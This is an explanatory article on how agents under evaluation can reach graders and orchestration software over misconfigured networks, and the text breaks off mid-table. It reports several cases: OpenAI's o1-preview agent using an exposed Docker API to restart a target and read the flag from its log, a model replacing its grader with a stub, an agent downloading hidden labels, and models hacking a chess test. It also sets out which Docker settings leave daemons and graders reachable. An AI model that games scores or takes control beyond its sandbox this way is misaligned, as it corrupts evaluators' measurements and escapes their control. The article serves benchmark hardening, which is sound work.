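# How AI agents reach graders and orchestration systems over a misconfigured network

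## The machines and programs in an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, most often a command line, so it can act on a computer as well as write text. Developers, government institutes and academics measure what agents can do by setting them tasks in a prepared environment, such as repairing a program, configuring a server or breaking into a deliberately weak machine. A separate program, the grader, then decides the score. Evaluators usually confine the agent's commands to one container or virtual machine, called the agent sandbox, and many keep the grader and the software that manages the test outside it. This separation protects the score only if the network configuration prevents the agent from contacting those other systems.

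Agents need to be confined because the system under test issues the commands. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that evaluators also struggle to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue goals of its own. The institute divides isolation into three axes: tooling, which limits what the model can run; host, which keeps it from taking over the underlying machine; and network, which limits what it can contact. The axes can overlap because software that controls the host may accept commands over a network, and a gap in network isolation is then also a gap in host isolation.

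### Containers, hosts and addresses

Docker, which makes widely used container software, defines a container as a runnable instance of an image, and an image as a read-only template for creating containers. In practice, a container is a group of processes with its own files and network settings. The host is the physical or virtual machine that runs the containers. Containers on the same host share its kernel, the core of the operating system, while each virtual machine has its own kernel.

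An orchestrator, such as Docker or Kubernetes, is software that creates, starts, inspects and stops containers. In Docker, this work is done by a daemon, a program that runs continuously in the background and acts on requests from other programs. Programs send these requests through the daemon's API, which defines a fixed set of available operations. A control interface is any interface through which an orchestrator receives commands. It can be a special file on the host, protected by ordinary file permissions, or a network address.

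An IP address is a number that other machines use to send data to a machine. A port is a second number that identifies one program at that address, so a single host can offer a website on one port and a database on another. A machine uses the loopback address to contact itself, and a program that accepts connections only at that address is normally closed to other machines. A container usually has its own loopback interface, so the same loopback address reaches the container when used inside the sandbox and the host when used on the host. A route is a table entry that specifies which network interface to use for traffic to a range of addresses, and a machine can't send traffic that matches no route. DNS, the Domain Name System, turns a name such as example.org into an IP address.

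By default, Docker gives a new container an IP address and lets it connect to outside networks through the host's connection. Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, generates a container configuration that turns the network off, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. But a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, so the sandbox has outbound internet access unless the evaluator repeats the setting in the new file.

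### One run, from start to score

An agent evaluation might require the agent to break into a server and recover a secret string, the flag. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation like this into six phases: setup, the agent phase, handoff, outcome computation, reward collection and release.

A trusted evaluation program controls the run. During setup, it has the orchestrator start the agent sandbox from an image. The orchestrator also starts a second container for this exercise's target, the server that the agent must attack. Inspect's documentation describes this setup, with a target container named "victim" into which the evaluation program copies the flag.

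The agent phase is a loop. The model service, which runs the language model, receives the task text and returns a command. The command runs in the sandbox, its output goes back to the model, and the model returns the next command. Frameworks differ in where they run the program that drives this loop, which affects whether the sandbox needs a network. Inspect runs it outside the sandbox. Its evaluation process calls the model service and sends commands into the sandbox through the orchestrator, so the sandbox can run without a network. Zheng and colleagues instead install the agent program, Anthropic's Claude Code, inside the container.

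An agent program inside the sandbox needs a path to the model service, and evaluators have to decide how tightly to restrict that path. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, put a relay on it. The relay is a small trusted program that forwards model requests and adds the access credentials itself. By default, it passes only requests for the model's output. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents in several fields, never places its own proxy inside a remote sandbox, and it disables the one combination of settings that would put the proxy there.

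When the agent stops, its work goes to the grader. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which measures how often agents exploit loopholes in their tasks, the grader checks only one output folder in the sandbox. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents configure software for deployment, the evaluation program collects only the files declared in the task in advance, destroys the agent's environment, lays the files over a clean copy in a new grader sandbox and runs the hidden checks there.

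The grader then computes the outcome by running tests, comparing values with expected answers or inspecting the state of a machine. The evaluation program collects and records the score. Zheng and colleagues treat release as a separate phase because logs and feedback from one run can carry protected information into the next.

The layout below combines these designs. Few evaluations have every part, and in Inspect the grader is code within the evaluation program.

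| Part | What it does | What it needs to contact | What the agent should be able to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sandbox | Runs the agent's commands | The target, the package mirror and sometimes the model service | Everything: it is the agent's workplace |
| Target | Plays the machine or service that the task is about | Usually only the agent sandbox | Whatever traffic the task calls for |
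| Grader | Decides the score | The collected output; sometimes the target, to check its state | Nothing over the network |
| Orchestrator | Creates, starts, inspects and stops containers | Every container, from the host's side | Nothing |
| Evaluation program | Runs the test and records the result | The orchestrator, the grader and the model service | Nothing beyond replies and command output |
| Package mirror | Supplies software packages for installation | Public package registries | Requests for packages |
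| Model service | Runs the language model | The evaluation program or a relay | Model requests, and only where the agent program sits in the sandbox |

The package mirror lets the agent install software, which many tasks require. *FDE-Bench* uses a logged proxy that lets the agent's container fetch container images, operating-system packages and language packages while staying on an internal network.

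### What control of the orchestrator is worth

If an agent finds a file it was never supposed to see, such as a list of expected answers, that spoils one task or perhaps one benchmark. Being able to send commands to the control interface gives it far more access. Through Docker's API, a client can create, start, stop and delete containers, attach storage to them, connect them to networks, and save a container's current state as a new image, which amounts to a copy of its files. If the same daemon manages the target, the grader and other agents' sandboxes, the agent can read and alter all of them, even if none of those containers has a flaw of its own.

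The host is also exposed. The daemon runs with root privileges (full administrative rights) unless the operator has chosen rootless mode, and it can start a container that has the host's entire file system attached and can change anything in it. Docker's security guide therefore says that only trusted users should control the daemon. It also warns that a firewall may block other machines from a control interface but leave it open to containers, a risk that applies directly to evaluations. Docker long ago moved the default interface from a network address to a special file on the host, and current versions refuse to start if someone exposes the API over the network without encryption. These changes make accidental exposure harder, but an operator can still publish the interface on purpose and misjudge who will be able to connect.

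An agent can also send the daemon commands without a network connection if an evaluator makes the daemon's special file available inside the agent sandbox. UK AISI warns that Inspect's checks on shared directories do not cover this mistake.

Some tasks require an agent that can run containers. *FDE-Bench* is about deployment, so each run gets its own Docker daemon on an internal network, which the evaluation program destroys afterwards. *FDE-Bench* claims only that this isolation guards against accidental and opportunistic access, which is probably the right claim for a daemon with high privileges.

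### Reading the answer, changing the score, changing the environment

An agent that reaches a system outside its sandbox could read the answer, change the score, or change the environment that the grader will examine. These actions leave different traces and require different repairs.

Reading the answer requires the least from an agent, because it does not have to alter anything. The work it submits can also look the same as honest work. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to decide which telecom records referred to the same customer. One agent found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. The grader ran in a separate environment and nobody tampered with it, and the submission passed all ten tests for full marks. Another agent had earned the same score by analysing the records, so comparing the submitted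 files with the right answer could not have distinguished the two.

To change the score, an agent has to interfere with the grader or the place where the result is stored. Houlamy and colleagues describe a case from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, in which a model replaced the evaluating program with a stub that accepted every submission. An agent could achieve the same result remotely if the grader accepted unauthenticated messages over a network.

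Changing the environment is subtler, because a grader that works correctly can still give the wrong result. In one attack that Houlamy and colleagues describe, an agent replaces a download utility in its container. The test setup later calls that utility, which installs a modified test runner that reports success regardless of the state of the work. An agent that controlled an orchestrator could do this on a larger scale. It could replace a hardened target with a weaker one, and a grader that checks only whether the agent got in would correctly report that it did.

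The US standards agency NIST (2025) argues that what matters is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, because an unintended solution can mean that the test is measuring something else. For the measurement, this is a problem whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Loopholes also distort comparisons between models, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions scores lower than one that does not.

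It is harder to establish how often agents take such openings. Zheng and colleagues closely examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking, their term for raising the score without doing the intended task, in 314 of them (69%). They selected these runs from more than 31,000, and the set includes exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited, so the 69% is not an estimate of the general rate. The set also covers every kind of loophole, most of which have nothing to do with the network.

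### Why graders left the agent's container

The simplest way to grade an agent's work is to run the tests in the environment where the agent did it, because the files are in place, the software is installed, and any server the agent started is still running. But the agent has had free use of that environment, often for hours. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "isolation failure" for cases where the agent and evaluator share an environment or even a single process, so whatever the agent modifies can affect the evaluation. They built an automated auditor and ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks. It produced working exploits for all ten and near-perfect scores on nine, without solving a single task. Isolation failure was one of eight classes of flaw behind those results, so moving the grader would not have fixed all of the flaws. The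 first item on their checklist for benchmark designers is to run evaluation code outside the agent's container or virtual machine, and a later item is to keep control sockets out of the agent's environment.

Frameworks have moved towards separating scoring from the agent's environment at different speeds, and some have done so only partly. Houlamy and colleagues compared several. METR's Task Standard runs the scoring code in the agent's container and relies on separate user accounts to keep the two apart. The harness for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, applies the agent's changes in a fresh container but determines the result from the test log, which the agent's code can influence. Inspect runs scorers outside the sandbox, but a scorer that needs to execute the agent's code typically does so inside the sandbox.

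Harbor (2026), the framework that runs the Terminal-Bench tasks, announced in May 2026 that a task could run its grader in a separate sandbox. The reasons included security, the freedom to give the grader different resources, and the ability to install its software in advance. The drawback is that the grader has access only to files copied into its sandbox, so it cannot check a server that the agent left running.

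Moving the grader to a separate environment appears to be worth the drawbacks. Zheng and colleagues traced which exploits each of six standard isolation measures would have prevented. A separate grader environment would have removed most of the exposure in four categories: hidden material visible to the agent, agent control over the grader's own files, undeclared files that slip into grading, and scores read from an untrusted place. None of the six measures would have helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass, or with tests too weak to tell a real solution from a fake. The analysis is retrospective, and an agent facing a separate grader might have looked for another way in.

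Separating the grader from the agent changes where the grader runs and which files the two share, but it does not determine who can send the grader traffic. Docker compares the containers on one host to physical machines connected to a common Ethernet switch. They can exchange traffic when the host's configuration permits it. An agent may therefore still be able to reach its grader over the network, even if the grader has a clean container, its own files and its own copy of the tests. The agent may also be able to reach the orchestrator that started them both, as it could in the o1 capture-the-flag episode of 2024.

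## The o1 capture-the-flag episode

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two language models trained to reason at length before they answer. It also published a system card, a developer's report on the safety tests it ran on a model. The card's cybersecurity section describes one attempt at one hacking task, during which the agent gained control of the software that ran the test's containers (OpenAI, 2024). The account is three short paragraphs and a diagram. Commentators have drawn many conclusions from it, and some of what they report isn't in it.

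### Which model, and which card

The episode is usually attributed to o1, but the model was a version of o1-preview that the public never used. OpenAI calls this version "pre-mitigation", a label for models that exist only for research. They went through different post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) and did not get the additional safety training that OpenAI gave the launch candidates. The final version of o1-preview scored about the same on hacking tasks as the pre-mitigation one. The difference in training could matter more for how readily a model exploits an unintended opening, but OpenAI published no comparison of that.

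OpenAI published two system cards with the same name, and the episode appears in the version dated 12 September 2024. The *o1 system card* of 5 December 2024 covers the full o1 model, and its cybersecurity section omits the episode. It reports that OpenAI did not observe in o1 the reward hacking on cybersecurity tasks that it had observed in o1-preview. OpenAI's web page for the card now carries the December text.

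The December statement is weak evidence that the behaviour had gone away. On the web page, OpenAI (2024) says it ran this group of tests on a near-final checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the model, which differed slightly from the released version. OpenAI had also updated its evaluation method between the two cards. If it had closed the misconfigured interface by then, o1 could not have used the same route again, and the lack of a repeat would be little evidence about the model. OpenAI does not say which of these changes, if any, explains why the behaviour did not recur.

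### The attempt, step by step

Capture-the-flag competitions are hacking contests in which participants recover flags from deliberately vulnerable systems. OpenAI tested o1 on more than a hundred challenges from these contests, at high-school, collegiate and professional level. In a typical web challenge, the contestant has to break into a separate machine over the network, through the vulnerable software it runs, and read the flag stored there. Other challenges supply an encrypted flag, or a program in which the contestant must find a weakness. The agent had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. It got 12 attempts at each task, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt.

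This challenge required the agent to find and exploit a vulnerability in software on a remote target container, but a bug in the evaluation infrastructure kept the container from starting. When the agent couldn't connect, it suspected a DNS problem, according to OpenAI, and scanned the challenge network for machines that responded. Scanning is ordinary in a hacking contest, and a human contestant would probably have done the same.

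The scan found the Docker daemon's API on the evaluation host, a virtual machine, but did not find the target. The agent could reach this control interface because the container network was misconfigured.

The agent used the API to list the containers running on the host and identified the broken target. It briefly tried to diagnose why the target had failed to start but could not fix it. It then had the daemon start a new instance of the target with a changed start command that wrote the flag to the container's log. The agent read the log through the same API.

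The last step could work only because a fresh copy of the target already contained the flag. In Inspect's setup, the evaluation program copies the flag into the target, so a new instance started by the agent would have had no flag to print. But an agent that controls the daemon could still read the files of a target that had started properly.

### Two faults, and what each would have done alone

Two things went wrong independently: the target did not start, and the orchestrator's control interface was reachable.

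If only the target had failed, the agent would have searched the network, found nothing useful, and either given up or used up its rounds. Nothing outside the sandbox would have been at risk, but the result would still have been wrong, because the log would show a failed attempt at a vulnerability that the agent never had the chance to attack. OpenAI selected challenges partly on whether they had a working task environment, so the target had presumably run at some point. A test of whether the target responds, run just before the agent starts, would catch a fault that developed after selection.

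Suppose the target had worked and the reachable API had been the only fault. In many attempts the agent would have gone straight to work on the target, and the misconfiguration would have stayed unnoticed. But agents routinely scan networks in hacking tasks, and one stuck on a hard vulnerability would have had dozens of rounds in which to find the API. This case is worse for the evaluator because a flag obtained while the target is running looks like a success unless someone reads the log of the agent's actions, whereas one obtained while the target is down is immediately suspicious. OpenAI does not state how many other attempts ran while the API was reachable.

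The agent looked around the network because its target was broken, and it found an interface it could reach. OpenAI presents the episode as an example of a model finding an easier way through tasks that are underspecified or that bugs should have made impossible. That description emphasizes the broken target. But if engineers had repaired only the target, they would have removed this agent's reason to scan and left the interface reachable for the next agent that did.

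### What the agent gained

Reaching a system outside the sandbox can help an agent in several ways, and here it let the agent read the answer. The agent also changed the environment by having a container created that the task didn't call for. It did this to get the flag, not to mislead a later inspection of the target.

OpenAI reports no contact with the grader and no change to it. The flag was correct, so a grader that only compares the submitted text with the expected text would have accepted it, as designed. It is unclear whether OpenAI counted this attempt as a success in its published figures. The answer would matter because OpenAI reported the share of tasks that a model solved given 12 attempts at each, so one flag obtained through the orchestrator could mark a whole task as solved. The near-final o1-preview solved only 2.5% of the professional challenges and the final version 7.3%,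 so a few false successes would noticeably distort the result.

Unintended solutions were common in these tests even without an infrastructure fault. OpenAI notes in a footnote to its results that most of the solutions o1-preview and o1-mini found were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. One challenge was meant to require an advanced Python technique, but a model solved it with a simple one. That is still evidence that the model can solve challenges of that kind, though perhaps easier ones than the organisers believed they had written. Reading the flag from the container log does not show whether the agent could have exploited the target's vulnerability, because it never had to.

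The agent arguably demonstrated a different skill. Finding an exposed control interface and knowing how to use it would help a real intruder, and OpenAI was trying to learn how useful its models would be to intruders. An evaluator could reasonably record the episode as a capability finding, but in a separate note, because the published percentage is supposed to measure how many of the set challenges a model can solve.

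### Troubleshooting, power seeking or escape

OpenAI calls the behaviour benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects from its models, but it also sees "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" in it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate things, such as resources and access, because these help with almost any goal. OpenAI sees these elements because the model gathered more resources (access to the Docker host) when its goal proved impossible, and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

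Most of the agent's actions are consistent with troubleshooting. An administrator who could not reach a server would also check its name, scan the network, list the containers and try to find out why one had not started. Critics of the more alarmed commentary also argue that a capture-the-flag challenge might well require modifying a service and starting the modified version, unless its rules forbid it. OpenAI did not publish the agent's instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke any. The final step is harder to explain as troubleshooting, because the agent had given up on repairing the target and instead started a container that printed the flag.

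The agent's behavior was "power seeking" only in a weak sense. It obtained and used far more access than the task had given it. But it found the API while looking for the target, and OpenAI does not report that it used the API for anything beyond the task, tried to keep the access for later, or interfered with other containers. Concerns about power seeking focus on systems that accumulate resources for general use, while this agent used one powerful tool once, for its task.

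In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, describes the model as having gone "hard" on the challenge and correctly separates the two flaws in the evaluation software. He attributes the model's behavior to its training. OpenAI reinforced chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, which taught the model to notice errors, back up and look for other approaches. Yudkowsky argues that the same persistence carried it through the broken challenge, and that no equally simple version of the model would solve hard problems but give up when a service is down.

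The first half of this argument has some support from OpenAI, which writes that reasoning skills contributed to more reward hacking than it had seen with GPT-4o, an earlier model. The second half goes well beyond the evidence. Developers could, for instance, reward a model for stopping and reporting a fault when people would want it to. Whether that would make the model much less capable elsewhere is an empirical question that one attempt by one model can't settle.

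Other commentators called the episode an escape. ZME Science, a popular science site, wrote that the system had shown it could break out of its virtual machine. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which draws on cybersecurity for lessons about AI safety, describes the Docker service as being on the real network, outside any sandbox, and concludes that the model "had essentially escaped its testing environment". Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues refer to the "o1 Docker escape" in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, which tested whether models would cheat at chess.

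OpenAI's account does not support the claim about the virtual machine. The daemon ran on the evaluation host, which was the virtual machine, so every action that OpenAI reports took place inside it. The claim about Docker is more accurate. In security work, a container escape usually means that a program gets past the container's isolation and acts directly on the host. OpenAI reports no flaw in that isolation. The agent sent requests to an interface that was open to it, and the daemon carried them out. But the practical difference is small, because control of a Docker daemon with its usual privileges is enough to take over the host. The agent had the means to escape from its container and, as far as OpenAI reports, used them only to read a log. It would be more exact to say that the agent gained control of the orchestrator, which is still serious.

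*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* also states that the model disregarded the competition's guidelines and that the test ran on an isolated network, which kept the model from easily getting any further. These details may be true, but they are missing from OpenAI's account.

The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* makes a different error by presenting the episode as a shortcut the model took instead of the intended path. There was no intended path in this attempt because the target was not running, and the agent first tried to restore it. The episode is therefore evidence only that the model cheats when it has no honest way to complete the task, which is a different fault from cheating when an honest way is available.

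### Containing the agent and protecting its score

OpenAI writes that its evaluation infrastructure does not rely on the isolation between container and host, or on the virtual machine's boundary, for security, and that it "remained secure as it was designed to" despite the misconfiguration.

This is a sensible way to test hacking agents. The engineers assume that an agent may take over its container and even the whole virtual machine, so they keep anything valuable out of both and rely on a barrier outside them. OpenAI does not describe that barrier, so outsiders have to trust that it works. Nothing in the episode contradicts this, since no reported action went beyond the virtual machine.

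But the statement covers only what the agent could do to OpenAI's other systems, not whether it could make its score invalid. Containment limits what an agent can damage or contact outside the test, but it doesn't ensure that the score reflects the ability the test is supposed to measure. Engineers who treat a whole virtual machine as expendable can contain the agent and still leave everything that determines the score within its reach. Here, a daemon that accepted the agent's requests controlled the target, the flag and the container logs.

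One strong barrier around the whole test may be enough for containment, and what the agent does inside makes little difference. Validity requires barriers inside the test, between the agent and each thing that could give it the answer or alter the result. A test can therefore succeed at one aim and fail at the other. An agent could also solve its task honestly and then escape, in which case its score would be accurate even though containment had failed.

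Evaluators can also protect validity after the run by reading what the agent did and discarding attempts that bypassed the task. Someone at OpenAI evidently noticed this attempt, although the company does not explain how. Such review works only if it includes successful attempts, because reviewers who look mainly at failures, for bugs that hold the model back, would skip an attempt that returned a correct flag.

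OpenAI does not say what other containers the agent could list. If some of them belonged to other runs, the evaluators would have had to check the results of those runs as well as discard this attempt.

### What one published attempt leaves open

The episode shows that a 2024 model could find a reachable control interface without being directed to it, understand what it was, and use it to obtain a flag. It does not show how often this happens. OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges and allowed 12 attempts at each, so every model it ran through the full set made at least 1,200 attempts. OpenAI does not report how many of these attempts had a broken target, how many had a reachable interface, or how often an agent found the interface and left it alone. OpenAI calls the episode one noteworthy example, which suggests there were others and that this was among the more striking.

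The account also omits what the model reported at the end. If the model submitted only the flag, the evaluators had to discover for themselves that the target was down and that the model had obtained the flag by other means. OpenAI has been more open since. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the Hugging Face platform, OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with it.

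Chess experiments provide some evidence that the behaviour was more than a fluke. Bondarenko and colleagues instructed models to win against a chess engine, and found that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 often hacked the test without being prompted to. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason at such length, did so only after being told that normal play would not work. This agrees with OpenAI's remark that reasoning skills contributed to reward hacking. The experiments cannot show how often episodes like the one with o1-preview occur, because that depends both on how agents behave when they are stuck and on how many evaluations leave a control interface reachable.

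## Why a separate container can still be reachable

In the o1 episode, the agent could send commands to the Docker daemon even though the two were in different places. People who build evaluations call a grader "separate" or "isolated" when it has its own process, file system, container or network, but only a separate network affects whether the agent can send it traffic.

Process separation gives the least protection. If a grader runs inside the agent's container under another user account, the operating system stops the agent from reading the grader's memory and private files. However, both programs use the same loopback address, so the agent can connect to any port the grader listens on. Filesystem separation hides the expected answers from an agent that searches the disk, but it does not stop the agent from requesting them from a server elsewhere.

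A container has separate processes and a separate filesystem, and usually its own network settings, but it can still be connected to every other container on the host. People probably overlook this because the combination looks like complete isolation. Network separation removes those connections, but not channels outside the agent's network, such as a file that two containers share or the work the agent submits.

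*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) is unusually exact about how its agents are isolated. They run in containers whose file systems leave out the benchmark's repository, the hidden graders, the reference solutions and the records of the session sequence, but Singh writes that "we do not claim network isolation". The benchmark tests whether software agents make good use of what they learned in earlier sessions. For example, an early session might record a reviewer's rule that exported files must carry a certain random marker. The task text in a later session omits the marker, and the agent's code passes only if it reproduces the marker exactly. An agent that could get the marker from anywhere except memory would make the measurement invalid.

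The answers may therefore have been within reach, although the results offer some indirect reassurance. In a separate audit that Singh preregistered, agents without external memory passed 21 of 180 attempts, and agents with a verbatim record of earlier events passed 82. If the markers had been easy to fetch over the network, the agents without memory would probably have passed far more often. Singh also ran a contamination scanner over the runs. This evidence covers only what those agents did, and a more resourceful agent in the same containers might look further. Still, the disclaimer is more useful than a statement that agents ran "in isolated containers", because readers can see from it what they would have to check for themselves.

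### How Linux gives a container its own network

Network separation on Linux starts with the network namespace, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own network resources. The Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)* lists these as including network devices, the software that handles IPv4 and IPv6 (the two versions of internet addressing), routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers. Two graders in different namespaces can therefore both listen on port 8000. This is also why a container has its own loopback address.

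A new namespace has no connection to anything outside it. Docker's *None network driver* shows a container in roughly this state, with the loopback device as its only network device. An agent in such a container can't send a packet to the grader, because no device leads out. Most tasks need some connection, though, and on an ordinary Docker network the orchestrator has the kernel build one:

1. The kernel creates a pair of virtual Ethernet devices, which work like the two ends of a cable. Whatever goes into one device arrives immediately at the other, according to Linux man-pages' *veth(4)*.
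2. One end of the cable goes into the container's namespace and receives an IP address. The other end stays in the host's namespace.
3. The host's end plugs into a bridge, a software version of a network switch. Every other container on the same network has its own cable to the same bridge.
4. The bridge itself normally receives an address that belongs to the host. The container gets a default route to that address, which means it sends traffic there whenever it has no more specific route.

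The host needs the address on the bridge so that containers can send traffic through it to other networks. Docker's *Bridge network driver* describes this address as the network's gateway. By default, the host also replaces the container's address with its own on outgoing traffic, so the traffic appears to outside machines to come from the host.

The gateway address also puts the host on the same network as every container on the bridge. The host forwards or drops packets addressed to other machines, but it delivers packets addressed to itself to whatever program is listening on the destination port. Firewall rules for forwarded packets don't affect this delivery, so an evaluator can block a container's access to the entire internet and still leave it able to connect to programs on the host.

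Docker puts its firewall rules for bridge networks in the host's namespace. An agent that gains full rights inside its container still can't delete those rules from there, because it can see only the container's own firewall. But the agent can still use any access that the rules wrongly allow.

### Host networking, bridges, internal networks and no network

Docker lets the operator choose among several arrangements, and they differ most in how they treat the host.

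| Docker setting | Internet | Other containers | Host services on the bridge address or on every address | Host services on loopback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host networking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Default bridge | Yes | All on the shared bridge | Yes | No |
| Internal network | No | Those on the same network | Yes, by default | No |
| No network | No | No | No | No |

The table assumes a Linux host with internet access and no firewall rules beyond Docker's own.

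With host networking, the container joins the host's network namespace and gets no address of its own. Docker's *Host network driver* says that the container's storage and processes remain isolated, so the agent still runs in a separate container. But the container shares the host's loopback address, so the agent can reach a daemon that an operator thought was private to the host. Docker's *Packet filtering and firewalls* says that Docker creates no firewall rules for this mode.

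Docker puts a container on its default bridge network when nobody has chosen another. Containers there can connect to every port of every other container on that network, including containers from unrelated work. Docker describes this as a risk and recommends a user-defined bridge, which connects only the containers that someone has attached to it. Evaluators using Inspect usually describe their containers in a file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts several containers together. UK AISI advises those who need a network to leave out the file's network-mode setting, because Compose then creates a network for that project alone. Setting the mode to "bridge" instead puts the container on the shared default bridge.

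Putting the agent and the grader on different bridge networks normally keeps them apart, because Docker's firewall rules block traffic between bridges. The exception is a published port, which connects a port on the host to a port in a container. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that publishing opens a port to containers on other bridge networks as well as to the outside, and that Docker publishes on all of the host's addresses unless the operator specifies one. An evaluator who publishes the grader's port to view it from a laptop may therefore also open it to the agent. Publishing on the host's loopback address makes the port reachable only from the host, although before Docker 28.0.0 other machines on the same local network segment could still reach it.

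Putting an agent on an internal Docker network lets it reach a target without internet access, but can also leave services on the host reachable. Containers on the network can reach one another, but they have no default route, and the host's firewall drops traffic between them and other networks. According to Docker's current reference for creating networks, they can still communicate with the gateway address, and so with suitably configured services on the host, including those that listen on the bridge address or on every address. To remove the host from the network, the operator must also set the gateway mode to "isolated", which creates the internal network without giving the bridge an address.

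An internal network leaves the host reachable by default. An evaluator who tests the network by trying to open a public website will see the attempt fail and may conclude that the agent can reach only its target.

### Where the daemon listens

The danger of a reachable host depends on which of its programs accept connections, and the most important one here is the Docker daemon. By default, the daemon accepts commands only through a local socket, which is a special file on the host. The socket has no IP address, so no mistake with routes or bridges can expose it.

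Operators who want to manage containers from another machine configure the daemon to also listen on a network address. If it listens on loopback, programs on the host and containers with host networking can connect, but a container on a bridge can't. If it listens on only one outward-facing address, such as the host's address on an office network, a container on an ordinary bridge can usually still connect, because the container sends the packet to its gateway and the host recognises the destination as one of its own addresses.

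Listening on every interface is the setting most likely to surprise people. An operator may choose it so that colleagues on the office network can reach a service, but the service then also listens on the host's address on each bridge, including bridges that Docker creates later for evaluations. Even containers on an internal network can reach it, unless the network uses the isolated gateway mode.

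Encrypting connections to the Docker daemon doesn't necessarily keep an agent out. Docker's daemon reference lists one option that turns on encryption and another that also verifies the client. With encryption alone, an agent that can connect can still send commands, though an eavesdropper can't read them.

An operator can still expose the local socket to a container by mounting it, which makes the host's file available inside. Network namespaces separate local sockets with abstract names, which exist only in the kernel. The Docker socket instead has a path in the file system, and Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* explains that sockets of this type follow the permissions of their directory. A request through the mounted socket goes directly to the daemon without using a virtual cable, a bridge or a route, so no firewall rule applies to it.

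Enhanced Container Isolation, a hardened mode of Docker Desktop, by default blocks containers from mounting the Docker socket because this would give them control over Docker Engine. Administrators can make exceptions for images they trust, but these should not include an image that runs an agent's commands.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking task on one Linux host and creates an ordinary bridge network for it. On that network, the host is 192.0.2.1, the agent sandbox is 192.0.2.10, the target is 192.0.2.20 and the grader is 192.0.2.30 (all addresses in this example are invented). The host also has an address on the office network, 198.51.100.7. The target runs a vulnerable web server, and the grader runs a service that accepts submissions. The Docker daemon listens on its usual local socket and also on every network interface, so that colleagues can manage containers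 from their desks. The host's only firewall rules are the ones Docker creates.

The table shows what the agent can connect to directly. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it, and changed cells are in bold.

| Change | Target | Grader | Docker daemon | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make the network internal | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |
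| Have the daemon listen on loopback instead of every interface | Yes | Yes | **No** | No |
| Move the grader to an internal network of its own | Yes | **No** | No | No |

Making the network internal stops the agent from downloading a published solution, but the agent can still connect to the grader at 192.0.2.30 and to the daemon at 192.0.2.1. Those two connections matter more to an evaluator worried about the score.

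The evaluator could also have protected the daemon by keeping its listening address and giving the internal network the isolated gateway mode. It makes sense to use this mode as well as moving the daemon to loopback, which protects the daemon from containers on any bridge but does nothing for other services. The isolated gateway mode protects every service on the host, including ones the evaluator has forgotten, but only from containers on this network.

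The order of the repairs also matters. If the evaluator had moved the grader first and left the daemon open, a "no" for the grader would have meant little, because an agent in control of the daemon could attach its own container to the grader's network.

In the last row, the agent can connect only to the target, but this isolation is fragile. Each row below makes one change to that configuration.

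| Single change to the closed configuration | Target | Grader | Docker daemon | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent sandbox host networking | Yes | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| Attach the agent sandbox to an ordinary bridge as well | Yes | No | No | **Yes** |
| Attach the grader to the agent's network as well | Yes | **Yes** | No | No |
| Mount the daemon's socket in the agent sandbox | Yes | No | **Yes** | No |
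| Take away the agent sandbox's network | **No** | No | No | No |

None of these fixes work if the agent's container uses host networking. The agent then shares the host's loopback address, where the daemon listens, and can connect directly to containers on any of the host's bridge networks, including internal ones.

An evaluator might well attach the agent's container to a second, ordinary network so that the agent can install packages. Docker's *Networking overview* presents a container on two networks, one internal and one with outside access, as a normal design. Here the second network gives the agent both internet access and a default route. If the daemon listened on 198.51.100.7, an agent on the internal network alone would have no route to it, but the package network would provide one.

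Developers may also attach the grader to the agent's network so that the grader can check whether the target's web server is still running. But the bridge carries traffic both ways, so the agent can also contact the grader. If the grader only opened connections and accepted none, the agent would gain less but could still send packets to the grader.

Mounting the socket changes only one cell in the table, but in practice control of the daemon gives the agent access to everything else. A list of direct connections understates the risk in such cases, as it does when the agent takes over a target that has connections of its own.

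Of these changes, only removing the network restricts the agent further, but it also makes this task impossible. It suits tasks in which the agent only edits files or runs programs locally.

### The same file under Docker and under Kubernetes

All of this describes Docker, but many evaluators write a Compose file on a laptop and then run the evaluation on a cluster, where other software reads the file. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes Hawk, METR's system for running Inspect evaluations, which normally uses Kubernetes. Hawk runs the services in a Compose file as pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers, and translates the file's network settings into policies for Cilium, software that filters the pods' traffic. Words such as "bridge" and "internal" stay in the file, but they no longer refer to a Docker bridge.

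The table below sets METR's translation beside the meaning that Docker gives the same setting. A sibling is another service in the same sandbox.

| Setting in the Compose file | Under Docker | Under Hawk: internet | Under Hawk: siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
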